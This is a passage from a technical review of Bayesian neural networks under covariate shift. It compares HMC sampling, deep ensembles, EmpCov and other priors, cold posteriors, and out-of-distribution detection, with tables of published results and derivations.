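*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two sources of variety in a very different kind of network. A prior-data fitted network trains on a huge number of artificial datasets. Given a new table with some labelled rows, it then predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without further training. The study tested several ways of averaging over the weights of such networks.

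They trained four sizes of a network called TabICLv2, with roughly 1.5 to 9 million weights, and evaluated them on 30 real classification datasets. The ensembles had eight members, or four for the largest size. They also ran a version of SMILE, the small-batch sampler described earlier, starting one chain from each ensemble member, and a variational method, IVON, which fits a separate Gaussian to each weight. These methods targeted a tempered posterior, because with unlimited artificial training data an ordinary posterior would shrink to almost zero width.

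Training used tables of up to 1,024 rows, so a test with 10,000 rows goes well beyond that range. The table shows each method's relative improvement in log-likelihood over a different baseline. Hülskamp and colleagues compared the ensemble with its average member, IVON with the network at the centre of its distribution, and the sampler with the ensemble it started from.

| Network size | Ensemble, 1,000 rows | IVON | Sampler | Ensemble, 10,000 rows | IVON | Sampler |
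|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | +3.10% | +2.48% | +0.27% | +2.65% | −0.24% | +0.35% |
| Small | +2.89% | +0.65% | +0.37% | +2.56% | −0.04% | +0.42% |
| Medium | +2.67% | +0.44% | +0.07% | +2.82% | −0.14% | +0.08% |
| Large | +1.69% | +0.18% | +0.27% | +1.81% | −0.06% | +0.32% |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging separately trained networks. Sampling around them adds at most 0.42% to what the ensemble provides, and another sampler gave no reliable gain despite an extensive search over its settings. IVON's improvement disappears on the longer tables, while the ensemble's remains.

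The sampled spread didn't damage predictions under this shift, even though the HMC results suggested it might. But the study changed the kind of task and the length of the table, and didn't corrupt the inputs. The chains also started from trained networks and seem to have explored only the area around them. Like the previous study, this one supports using several separate training runs, but it doesn't test the free-directions explanation.

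### Ensembles that keep the prior's spread

Some ensemble methods deliberately keep the uncertainty that ordinary weight decay removes. An anchored ensemble is the simplest case. Before training, each member draws a random weight setting $a$ from the prior, and the penalty then pulls its weights towards $a$ instead of towards zero:

$$L(w)+\frac{1}{2\alpha^2}\lVert w-a\rVert^2.$$

Along a free direction, only the penalty affects training, so each member ends at its anchor. Across many members, the free weights therefore follow the prior distribution exactly. On corrupted images, an anchored ensemble should have the same random disturbances along these directions as a BNN, even though each member is trained by ordinary optimization.

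Randomized prior functions should have a similar problem. Each ensemble member adds the output of a trainable network to that of a fixed random network, and training adjusts only the first so that the sum fits the data. The fixed network keeps its random weights on dead pixels. Those pixels never change during training, so fitting the data does not require the trainable network to correct for those weights. If a corruption brightens the pixels, the fixed network's output changes unpredictably, and the member's prediction changes with it. The size of this effect depends on how much the method scales the random network's output.

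Repulsive ensembles train their members together, with an extra term that pushes them apart. The effect under corruption should depend on how this term measures distance. If it compares weights, members can easily separate along free directions, because moving along them doesn't worsen the fit to the training data, and the ensemble would lose some of its protection. If it compares predictions on the training images, it doesn't push members apart along free directions, and weight decay can still bring the weights along them to zero.

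These are predictions from the theory, not experimental results. Anchored ensembles would be especially useful for testing the theory because they require only ordinary training and would work with networks too large for full-batch HMC. One could train an anchored and an ordinary ensemble with the same architecture, data and penalty strength, then test both on images with noise added along the low-variance components of the training images. If the theory is right, only the anchored ensemble should lose much accuracy.

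## Changing the prior or the temperature

The posterior equals the prior along directions that the training data don't constrain, so the prior alone determines how strongly a corruption disturbs the sampled networks. One fix is to use a prior that is narrow along those directions and wide elsewhere. Another is to sharpen the whole posterior with a temperature below 1, which also narrows a Gaussian prior. Both make BNNs more robust to noise, but neither works for every corruption.

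### The EmpCov prior

Izmailov and colleagues built a prior for the first layer from the empirical covariance of the training inputs, and called it EmpCov. With the inputs $x_i$ centred so that they average to zero, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top,$$

and each neuron's incoming weights have the prior $\mathcal N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)$. Here $\alpha$ sets the overall scale (it is no longer a standard deviation) and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. The later layers keep an ordinary Gaussian prior.

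Along any direction $p$ of length 1, the prior variance of the weights is

$$p^\top(\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)\,p = \alpha\,p^\top\Sigma\,p+\epsilon,$$

where $p^\top\Sigma\,p$ is the variance of the training inputs along $p$. Suppose that $x_i^\top p$ has the same value $c$ for every training input. Then

$$\Sigma p = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i x_i\,(x_i^\top p) = \frac{c}{n-1}\sum_i x_i = 0,$$

because the inputs sum to zero, and the prior variance along $p$ is just $\epsilon$. The posterior still equals the prior there, but now both are narrow. In the earlier illustration with 64 dead pixels and a noise level of 3, the disturbance to a hidden unit has standard deviation $24\sqrt\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ that is 0.24, a tenth of its value under the ordinary prior.

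EmpCov also covers the nearly constant directions that the theorem leaves out. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a direction with input variance 1 gets a prior variance of about 0.01, and one with input variance 0.0001 gets 0.000001 plus $\epsilon$. Under the ordinary prior, the second direction kept almost all of its prior variance of 0.01.

The drawback of EmpCov is that it assumes the useful information lies where the inputs vary most. It gives the same model as an independent standard Gaussian prior with rescaled inputs, in which each principal component is multiplied by $\sqrt{\alpha\lambda+\epsilon}$, where $\lambda$ is its variance. If one component has ten times the variance of another, it contributes ten times as much to the prior variance of a neuron's input under an independent prior, and about a hundred times as much under EmpCov. The data can hardly correct this assumption in directions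 with very little variance.

A convolutional filter is applied only to patches of an image, so the relevant covariance is over patches rather than whole images. Izmailov and colleagues compute it from all the patches the filter is applied to in training. For a 5×5 filter, it is a 25×25 matrix on grey images and a 75×75 matrix on colour images.

Izmailov and colleagues defend computing a prior from the training set on the ground that it uses only the inputs and never the labels. A BNN models the labels given the inputs, so the prior may depend on the inputs. Empirical Bayes usually sets the prior's parameters using the labels too, and so uses the same evidence twice. The defence seems right, but adding training images changes the prior, so one can't simply use the posterior from the first thousand images as the prior for the next thousand.

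### Where EmpCov works and where it fails

Izmailov and colleagues tested EmpCov with full-batch HMC on the fully connected MNIST network and the small convolutional CIFAR-10 network. EmpCov outperformed the Gaussian prior on most of the shifted test sets and made the BNN competitive with a deep ensemble of ten. The gains were largest on noise, as expected from the theory, and on photographs from SVHN and STL-10. On CIFAR-10, the BNN with EmpCov was the only variant that consistently matched the ensemble's log-likelihood and ECE.

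The gain on SVHN is harder to explain. The fully connected BNN with a Gaussian prior already performed as well as the MAP solution there, so EmpCov did more than correct a disadvantage relative to MAP.

On low-contrast CIFAR-10 images, the BNN with EmpCov was still less accurate than the MAP solution. This fits the theory, because lowering the contrast pulls pixel values towards an average, which shrinks the existing variation and adds little along the constant directions, the only ones that EmpCov protects.

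The convolutional network on MNIST was a more serious disappointment:

| Corruption | Gaussian prior | EmpCov |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.7% | 58.3% |
| Impulse noise | 90.7% | 96.5% |

EmpCov did not significantly improve results on brightness or fog, and it slightly lowered accuracy on striped digits. Brightness and fog affect a filter's output mainly through the sum of its weights. Overall brightness varies widely between training patches, so EmpCov gives this sum a wide prior.

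Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposed a second prior, SumFilter, which multiplies the ordinary Gaussian by a Laplace density on the sum of each first-layer filter's weights:

$$p(w)\ \propto\ \mathcal N(w\,|\,0,\alpha^2 I)\times \text{Laplace}\Bigl(\sum_{a,b} w_{a,b}\,\Big|\,0,\gamma^2\Bigr).$$

A filter whose weights sum to zero responds to differences within a patch but not to its overall brightness. With the SumFilter prior, the convolutional BNN matched or beat the MAP solution on every MNIST-C corruption except impulse noise and Canny edges. The prior did not help with the Gaussian noise that Izmailov and colleagues had added to the benchmark. In the fully connected network, it helped only with fog and brightness. EmpCov and SumFilter help with different failures, but the published results do not include the obvious next experiment of using both at once.

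A test of EmpCov on the ResNet-20, where the problem first appeared, is also missing. There are reasons to expect it to help less there. SGLD should spread out along first-layer free directions about as much as HMC does, yet it was robust in that network. EmpCov also does not change the prior on later layers, where dead neurons can create other free directions.

### When the misleading direction has high variance

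EmpCov is one of a family of priors aligned with the principal components. Izmailov and colleagues also tried priors whose variance along component $i$ is proportional to $\lambda^i$, for a decay rate $\lambda$ below 1, regardless of the component's actual variance. On MNIST-C, faster decay helped with Gaussian noise and zigzag lines but hurt with translation and fog. The best decay rate therefore depends on the corruption, which is unknown at training time.

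They motivate the wider family with the example of digits written on patterned wallpaper. The pattern could account for much more of the variance than the digits, in which case EmpCov would favour the pattern.

Shift-MNIST tests this concern. The training images contain ten modified pixels that perfectly predict the label, and the test images lack this cue. A network can fit the training set by using the digit, the ten pixels, or both.

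| Method | Fully connected: accuracy | Log-likelihood | Convolutional: accuracy | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.7% | −0.527 | 48.6% | −2.206 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.7% | −0.527 | 73.0% | −1.041 |
| BNN, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | −0.598 | 64.3% | −1.326 |
| BNN, EmpCov | 87.0% | −1.146 | 64.4% | −1.450 |

The BNN with the Gaussian prior has the highest accuracy with the fully connected network. With the convolutional network, it beats a single network by almost 16 points but falls well short of the ensemble. The EmpCov prior doesn't change the convolutional BNN's accuracy, but it lowers the fully connected BNN's by almost four points and worsens the log-likelihood of both.

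EmpCov can't help here because the planted pixels vary a great deal in training. Suppose one planted pixel is 1 for a single digit class and 0 for the other nine. If the classes are equally common, the pixel's variance is $0.1\cdot0.9 = 0.09$, and the prior variance of its weight is $0.09\,\alpha+\epsilon$. If the pixel were black in every training image, the prior variance would be $\epsilon$. Izmailov and colleagues report that the largest principal components of the Shift-MNIST training set put heavy weight on the planted pixels. EmpCov therefore encourages large weights on these pixels, and removing them at test time shifts the predictions further.

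This failure also differs in kind from the dead-pixel failure, in which the training labels gave no information about a weight. Here, fitting the labels favors using the weight wrongly, and the covariance of the inputs cannot be used to distinguish a cue from a digit.

### Priors with other shapes

A less targeted idea is to replace the Gaussian with a distribution that has heavier tails. Fortuin and colleagues had found that the weights of networks trained with SGD look more like a Laplace or Student-t distribution than a Gaussian, so such priors seem more realistic. Izmailov and colleagues tried three on MNIST: Laplace, Student-t, and "exp-norm" priors, whose density is proportional to

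$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^p}{2\alpha^2}\right).$$

This is the Gaussian when $p=2$, and smaller $p$ gives heavier tails. They ran the Laplace prior with both architectures and the other two priors with only the fully connected network.

- The Laplace prior did about as badly as the Gaussian on Gaussian noise but beat the MAP solution on striped digits.
- Student-t priors matched or beat MAP on all the corruptions that move or deform the digit. They did much worse on Gaussian noise, brightness and fog.
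- Exp-norm priors matched MAP on shot noise and beat it on stripes, but lost on the other corruptions. They also lowered accuracy on clean digits.

None of these changes closed the gap, and the theory explains why, at least for noise. A dead pixel's weights follow their prior, whatever its shape, and the variance of the disturbance to a hidden unit depends only on the variance of such weights. A Laplace prior therefore disturbs the unit as much as a Gaussian prior of equal variance, on average over networks.

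Making the Gaussian prior narrower reduces the disturbance, but one width has to suit all the weights. In their first paper, Izmailov and colleagues varied the prior's scale on noisy MNIST and couldn't close the gap to SGD at a temperature of 1. On ordinary CIFAR-10 and IMDB data, very small prior variances over-regularized the network.

The choice of prior matters more under covariate shift than on ordinary test data. On IMDB, the accuracy of HMC was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic prior. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the details of the weight prior have only a minor effect on performance, but their EmpCov results show that this conclusion doesn't hold for shifted inputs.

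### Cold posteriors and the dispute over them

A cold posterior is the ordinary posterior raised to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ below 1:

$$p_T(w|\mathcal D)\ \propto\ \bigl(p(\mathcal D|w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}.$$

Raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ has the same effect as counting every training example $1/T$ times. At $T=0.01$, 50,000 images count as five million. Raising a Gaussian prior to the same power multiplies its variance by $T$. As $T$ goes to zero, the tempered posterior concentrates on its modes, and sampling from it comes to resemble training a deep ensemble.

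Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) argued in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that BNNs need a temperature below 1 even on ordinary test data. They sampled a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a CNN-LSTM on IMDB with a small-batch method. At $T=1$, both predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. On CIFAR-10, results improved consistently below $T=0.1$ and stayed good down to $T=0.0001$. On IMDB, the best range was roughly 0.01 to 0.2. They took this as a sign of a problem with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling, since a correct Bayesian analysis shouldn't gain from counting its data ten times, as happens at $T=0.1$.

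The HMC study contradicted them, since its BNNs beat both single networks and deep ensembles at $T=1$ on the same two tasks. Izmailov and colleagues also ran HMC on IMDB at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. Accuracy and log-likelihood were best at $T=1$, though colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated.

They reran Wenzel and colleagues' code with and without data augmentation, and with two kinds of normalization layer, to find the cause of the disagreement on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy.

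| Setting | $T=1$ | $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| FRN, augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch normalization, no augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| FRN, no augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helps by about four points with augmentation and hurts without it, whichever normalization the network uses. This is good evidence that augmentation drives the effect in this setup, even though each figure comes from a single chain of a biased sampler. It settles only the CIFAR-10 half of the dispute. For the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues point to the sampler's settings. They got 85.5% at $T=1$ with the released code's defaults, where Wenzel and colleagues had reported 81%.

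A cold posterior still has the best accuracy in the table. Most people training image networks want data augmentation, which gives them a practical reason to cool the posterior.

### What a low temperature does under shift

A cold posterior might help on shifted data even if it isn't needed on ordinary test data. In the first HMC paper, lowering the temperature to 0.001 made the fully connected MNIST network perform as well as SGD under Gaussian noise. Izmailov and colleagues guessed that this would also work on CIFAR-10-C.

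The follow-up tested $T=0.01$ on more corruptions, with smaller networks than the ResNet-20, and the guess was mostly wrong. On MNIST, cooling helped with some kinds of noise, hurt performance on brightness and stripes, and gave no significant improvement on average. On CIFAR-10, it again helped with noise and made a marginal difference on other corruptions, but it significantly lowered accuracy on clean images. In a further MNIST test with temperatures of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the lower two again helped with noise and did little elsewhere.

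The theory of free directions explains the gain on noise. The likelihood is constant along a free direction and stays constant when raised to any power, so the cold posterior along that direction is the cold prior, with variance $T\alpha^2$ instead of $\alpha^2$. The next table applies this to the priors in the follow-up, which used a wider prior for its cold CIFAR-10 runs.

| Run | Prior variance | Standard deviation along a free direction |
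|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $T=1$ | 1/100 | 0.1 |
| MNIST, $T=0.01$ | 1/100 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, $T=1$ | 1/100 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, $T=0.01$ | 1/3 | 0.058 |

Lowering the temperature shrinks the random weights by a factor of ten on MNIST but by less than a factor of two on CIFAR-10, where the wider prior cancels most of the effect. The weak CIFAR-10 results are therefore a poor test of what a low temperature could do with a narrower prior.

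Izmailov and colleagues originally gave a different reason for the gain, namely that a cold posterior concentrates on networks that fit the training data better. Lowering $T$ has this effect and also reduces the variance along free directions. Cooling only the likelihood could separate the two effects, because it sharpens the fit but leaves free directions with their full prior variance. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) lists several studies in which this partial cooling improved results on ordinary data. If the free directions matter most, partial cooling should do little against noise along the low-variance components of MNIST.

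The losses on brightness are harder to explain, because cooling should move the BNN towards the MAP solution, which did much better than HMC on brightened digits. A single chain of 100 iterations may explore a very cold posterior badly, but no published check settles this.

### What tempering stands in for

Later work has mostly studied why cooling helps on ordinary data. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) attributes the benefit to underfitting. CIFAR-10 has very few wrong labels, so a good model should be almost certain about its training images. With data augmentation, the usual likelihood undercounts the data, and the BNN treats clean labels as noisy. The paper's untempered ResNet-20 posteriors had low confidence on the training images regardless of the Gaussian prior's width.

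Other explanations remain possible. Marek and colleagues report that Nabarro and colleagues found the effect even with a more principled form of augmentation, and that Noci and colleagues found it grew as the training set shrank, which suggests that the prior is poor. Aitchison attributed the effect to the curation of benchmark datasets, where several labellers often had to agree on an image's label. The HMC results count against curation as a full explanation, because CIFAR-10 is just as curated without augmentation.

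In regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a Gaussian prior of variance $\alpha^2$, the cold posterior at temperature $T$ is the ordinary posterior of a model with noise variance $T\sigma^2$ and prior variance $T\alpha^2$. A classifier has no noise variance to adjust, and its cooled probabilities no longer sum to 1. For example, two class probabilities of 0.5 each, cooled to $T=0.1$, sum to about 0.002. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) nevertheless argues that a tempered posterior is a proper Bayesian posterior for a changed likelihood and prior, where the prior may depend on the training inputs.

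Marek and colleagues looked for a prior that would do the job without tempering. Their "confidence prior" multiplies the density by

$$\Bigl(\max_k \hat y_k\Bigr)^{1/T-1}$$

for each training image, where $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. If the top class is the right one, multiplying this by the ordinary likelihood $\hat y_y$ gives $\hat y_y^{1/T}$, which is the cold likelihood. Unfortunately the result has so many local maxima that samplers get stuck.

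Their practical alternative, DirClip, gives higher density to very small predicted probabilities, down to a cut-off. With DirClip, the test accuracy of the ResNet-20 trained with augmentation rose from 89% to almost 94%, close to that of the cold posterior. But with three classes, one version of DirClip gives a prediction split almost evenly between two of them about 300 times the density of a 99% confident prediction, because the third probability is tiny. At DirClip's stronger settings, sampling worked only when it started from a network that already classified every training image correctly.

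A more recent case comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent gathers its own training data. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian Q-learning at five temperatures on a set of small Atari-like games, with 50 random seeds each. Performance was clearly better at lower temperatures, so the effect can evidently occur without augmented photographs.

### Priors on functions, noise on units and unlabelled test images

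DirClip and the confidence prior are function-space priors, which assign a density to a network's predictions instead of its weights. Such a prior doesn't avoid the trouble with free weights if it depends only on predictions for the training images. Those predictions don't change along a free direction, so the likelihood and the prior's extra factor are both flat there, and the weights keep the spread of the Gaussian prior that DirClip still needs. DirClip may therefore match a cold posterior on clean CIFAR-10 but lack its robustness to noise. Marek and colleagues tested only ordinary images, so this remains a prediction.

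A function-space prior would have to include predictions on inputs outside the training distribution, such as noisy images, to narrow the free directions. Choosing those inputs amounts to guessing which corruption the model will face.

Node-based BNNs, an existing method that Trinh and colleagues adapted to covariate shift in 2022, put the randomness in the hidden units instead of the weights. Each unit's output gets a random multiplier, while each weight has a single fitted value. During training, the multipliers act somewhat like corruptions of the input, so the network learns to tolerate such corruptions. Free weights should also do little harm if training includes weight decay, which shrinks them towards zero as in a MAP solution.

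Methods that are allowed to use unlabelled test images have an easier task. One of them is ShiftMatch, which brought HMC level with the deep ensemble on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Importance weighting, an older approach, weights each training example by $p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, so that examples typical of the test distribution count for more. This can't constrain a free direction. If a pixel is black in every training image, it stays black however the images are weighted, and the posterior of its network weight remains the prior. The ratio is also undefined for a noisy image, because the image lies outside the hyperplane that contains all the training images, and $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is zero there.

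## Disagreement as a warning and the average as an answer

When several networks all fit the training data, the average of their outputs is a prediction, and the spread of their outputs indicates how weakly the training data constrain that prediction. In the toy model with $c = -1, 0, 1$, the average at $x = 3$ is 3, but the outputs range from −3 to 9, which is a warning not to rely on the average. A set of networks can be bad for prediction but good for warning, so HMC samples could still give better warnings than deep ensembles on corrupted images, even though their averages are worse.

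### Detecting images from other datasets

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means distinguishing inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that don't. Izmailov and colleagues tested it with the ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, using images from CIFAR-100 and SVHN as the OOD inputs. They scored each image by the confidence of the averaged prediction, which is the probability of its top class. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC-ROC), which here is the chance that a random OOD image gets a lower confidence than a random CIFAR-10 test image.

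| Foreign images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

ODIN and Mahalanobis are specialized detectors. ODIN rescales the class scores and slightly alters the input to increase the difference in confidence. The Mahalanobis method measures how far a network's internal features for an image are from those of the training classes.

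HMC beats the ensemble on both datasets, but a lead of 0.004 on CIFAR-100 means little without a measure of variation between runs. The lead on SVHN is larger, but both methods are far behind the Mahalanobis detector there, which directly compares each image with the training data.

These figures don't measure disagreement between the samples, because neither the confidence nor the entropy of an averaged prediction shows whether the networks make conflicting predictions or are all uncertain. For example, every network may be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a familiar object, even if the photograph isn't out of distribution. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, a 2021 paper on ensembles whose members are pushed apart, recommends measuring disagreement directly for this reason.

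It is unclear whether a measure of disagreement among samples would improve HMC's detection. The samples' predictions also disagree on ordinary test images, more often than a single sample is wrong, and each of these images could cause a false alarm. One could settle this by computing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the published samples' predictions for each image and using it as the score.

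More recent evidence favours Bayesian detection when training data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared five Bayesian scores with four non-Bayesian ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using at most 5,000 training images, and found that the Bayesian scores did better than their non-Bayesian counterparts. In the separate experiments with very small MNIST training sets, HMC was up to 13 points less accurate than the MAP solution. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive, but scarce data could plausibly explain both results by allowing the sampled networks to differ.

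### Honest ignorance or a bad prior

One view is that HMC's poor accuracy on corrupted images isn't a failure. The training images contain no noise in the corners, so the data provide no basis for a prediction, and the model should have low confidence. On this view, people should use a BNN's uncertainty to flag such images and shouldn't expect the BNN to classify them.

Izmailov and colleagues reject the idea that HMC gives up accuracy in exchange for better uncertainty estimates. They point out that many of the images are still clearly recognizable, and that deep ensembles also have better log-likelihood and calibration than HMC under heavy corruption. They add that good detection and good accuracy under shift need not conflict, since deep ensembles improve on a single network in both.

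The argument that people can still recognize the images is weaker than it looks. A person recognizes a frog through noise partly because she has seen noise before and knows that it doesn't change what is in the picture, and the training set doesn't contain this information.

The log-likelihood comparison is harder to dismiss, because if the true labelling rule were a random draw from the BNN's prior, the exact BMA would have the best expected log-likelihood of any method using the same data, even on shifted inputs. Leaving aside sampling errors, the ensemble's clear lead under heavy corruption is therefore evidence against the prior. Under an independent Gaussian prior, a corner pixel is as likely to matter as one in the middle of the digit. The BNN's uncertainty about a bright corner is correct given that prior, but the prior leaves out the common knowledge that corner pixels matter less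 in handwritten digits.

### Uncertainty far from the data

Two 2021 papers make the more general argument about priors that nothing in Bayesian inference guarantees high uncertainty away from the training data (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*; D'Angelo and Henning, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*). Detection by disagreement works only if the sampled networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

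Their thought experiment has only two hypotheses, $g$ and $h$, which make different predictions everywhere. If $g$ generates the data, a modest number of observations rules out $h$. The uncertainty then disappears for all inputs, including those that look nothing like the training data.

To avoid sampling errors, they mostly study Gaussian processes, which have an exact formula for the posterior in regression. A BNN with suitably scaled priors becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide. The prior of a Gaussian process with mean zero depends only on its kernel $k(x,x')$, the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After one noise-free observation at $x_1$, the variance at $x$ is

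$$k(x,x)-\frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)}.$$

Whether the variance grows with distance from the data depends on the prior. With the RBF kernel, $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$, the variance is $1-\exp(-(x-x_1)^2/\ell^2)$. This is 0 at the training point $x_1$, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.98 at $2\ell$, so a high variance indicates that $x$ is far from the training point. With the kernel $k(x,x')=xx'$, every function is a straight line through the origin, so one observation at $x_1 \neq 0$ determines the slope and the variance is $x^2-x^2=0$ however far $x$ is from the data.

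D'Angelo and Henning found that common network architectures don't behave like the RBF kernel. For an infinitely wide ReLU network, the prior variance differs between inputs, and the kernel doesn't measure distance. On a small problem with two clusters of data, this network's uncertainty didn't follow the data well, and HMC on networks of moderate width gave similar results. Networks with cosine activations behaved much more like the RBF kernel.

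Their evidence from images is weaker. They trained an infinitely wide ReLU network to tell two digits apart, then compared its most uncertain ordinary test digit with its least uncertain picture of clothing. The digit had much higher uncertainty, which shows that the two groups overlap but not how often detection fails.

They also argue that good generalization can conflict with good detection. On data with a known periodic pattern, a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel had a mean squared test error of 0.014, against 0.029 with the RBF kernel. The reported spreads are large (0.008 and 0.016), but the periodic kernel also explained the training data better. However, its uncertainty was low far from the data, where the RBF kernel's was high, so the knowledge of the pattern that improved its predictions also removed the warning that inputs were unfamiliar.

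D'Angelo and Henning apply the same reasoning to the priors that Izmailov and colleagues propose for covariate shift. Such a prior has to specify how to generalize to new inputs, where the "data cannot speak for themselves". EmpCov does this by giving the weights a narrow prior along directions in which the training inputs don't vary. The sampled networks then largely agree about an image shifted along those directions, whether or not the shift is meaningful. Izmailov and colleagues report accuracy, log-likelihood and ECE for EmpCov, but not OOD detection, which might get worse.

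This account fits the evidence better than the view that the BNN's disagreement accurately reflects its uncertainty. It explains why exact inference can produce too much disagreement on a noisy digit and too little on an input far from the data, since the prior determines the result in both cases.

### When no model is right

In 2000, Domingos argued that Bayesian averaging of classifiers can overfit, and Minka replied that Bayesian averaging is not a method for combining models. Their exchange concerned cases where the model class contains no good solution. The HMC results involve a different failure, so they don't support Domingos's argument.

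Suppose the only two models of a coin put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.7, and the coin is actually fair. After 100 flips with 50 heads, a posterior that starts from even odds favours the 0.7 model by about 800,000 to 1, so the BMA gives heads a probability of 0.7. A fixed mixture with 40% weight on the first model and 60% on the second would give the correct probability of 0.5. The BMA misses this because the posterior concentrates on the model that fits the data better, even though both models are wrong.

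Izmailov and colleagues call their case orthogonal to the coin example because it comes from a lack of contraction. More flips concentrate the coin posterior further on the wrong answer, while more ordinary digits don't change the weights on dead pixels. Adding a model with probability 0.5 would fix the coin example, but adding hidden units to the MNIST network would only add more weights on the same dead pixels.

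### What agreement between ensemble members proves

Members of a deep ensemble can agree because the data determine the answer, or because training gave them all the same arbitrary solution. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a minimal example in which the training data never determine the answer. The input $x$ is 0 or 1. All the training inputs are 0, where the label is a fair coin flip. At $x=1$ the label equals a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. No amount of training data provides information about this bit, but a single labelled example at $x=1$ reveals it.

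Suppose we fit the logistic model $p(y=1|x)=1/(1+e^{-(b+wx)})$ to these data. The data put $b$ near 0 but don't constrain $w$, just as they wouldn't constrain the weight on a dead pixel. With enough weight decay, every ensemble member has $w$ near 0 and predicts 0.5 at $x=1$. The BNN's average is also 0.5, by symmetry.

The ensemble and the BNN both average 0.5, but they differ in how much their individual predictions disagree. The ensemble members all predict 0.5, as they would if the label at $x=1$ were also a coin flip. With a wide prior on $w$, most of the BNN's samples are confident, half of them in each label, which correctly indicates that the answer exists but the data don't determine it. This warning depends on the prior too. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, about 95% of the samples would predict between 0.45 and 0.55, and the BNN would look much like the ensemble.

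Young also derives how much ensemble members disagree when they fit the training data exactly and nothing shrinks their free weights. The variance of their predictions at $x$ is

$$s^2\lVert x_{\text{free}}\rVert^2,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights and $x_{\text{free}}$ is the part of $x$ along directions that the training data leave free. In a linear model with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation $\alpha$, the posterior variance from the same directions is $\alpha^2\lVert x_{\text{free}}\rVert^2$. If the starting weights are half as wide as the prior, the ensemble therefore has a quarter of the posterior variance. Young's experiments matched the ensemble formula with a median relative error of 1.9%.

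Weight decay reduces this variance further. By the earlier estimate for the ResNet-20 ensemble, it shrinks free weights to about 2% of their starting size, which leaves less than 0.1% of the variance they would otherwise contribute. Agreement between such members shows only that one training procedure reliably leads to one prediction, and other networks consistent with the data might predict something else.

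Ensembles don't always agree on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues found much more disagreement between separately trained networks on SVHN than between samples around one solution. But Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, questioned how much that disagreement adds to the confidence of a single network. They define the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ as $U(p)=1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which splits exactly for an ensemble with members $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and average $\bar p$:

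$$U(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\lVert p_m-\bar p\rVert^2}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{members' own uncertainty}}.$$

In tests of ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But among images with the same average uncertainty within the members, disagreement was nearly the same for both groups, and the difference was at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Most of the extra disagreement under shift therefore comes with a drop in the members' own confidence, which one can measure with a single network.

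Abe and colleagues also found that performance on ordinary data and performance on shifted data are related in the same way for ensembles as for single networks. In the ResNet-20 comparison, HMC falls well below a trend of this kind. The ensemble's advantage over HMC therefore need not come from better representing the uncertainty that the data leave.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studies networks that pass information between linked data points, such as neighbouring traffic sensors, and finds that separate training runs converged to very similar functions. Under covariate shift, the errors grew but the ensemble members still agreed, and the ensemble improved the log-likelihood by less than 3%. The members seem to agree because these networks smooth over neighbouring points, so free weights are not the only source of misleading agreement.

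*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, concludes that users must check whether ensemble members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble does not explicitly compare a new input with the training data. In *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) instead propose choosing a prior explicitly and training the members so that their disagreement approximates the uncertainty of the resulting Bayesian posterior. The disagreement then depends on a stated assumption rather than on how training happened to turn out, but someone still has to choose the prior.

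### Telling relevant disagreement from irrelevant disagreement

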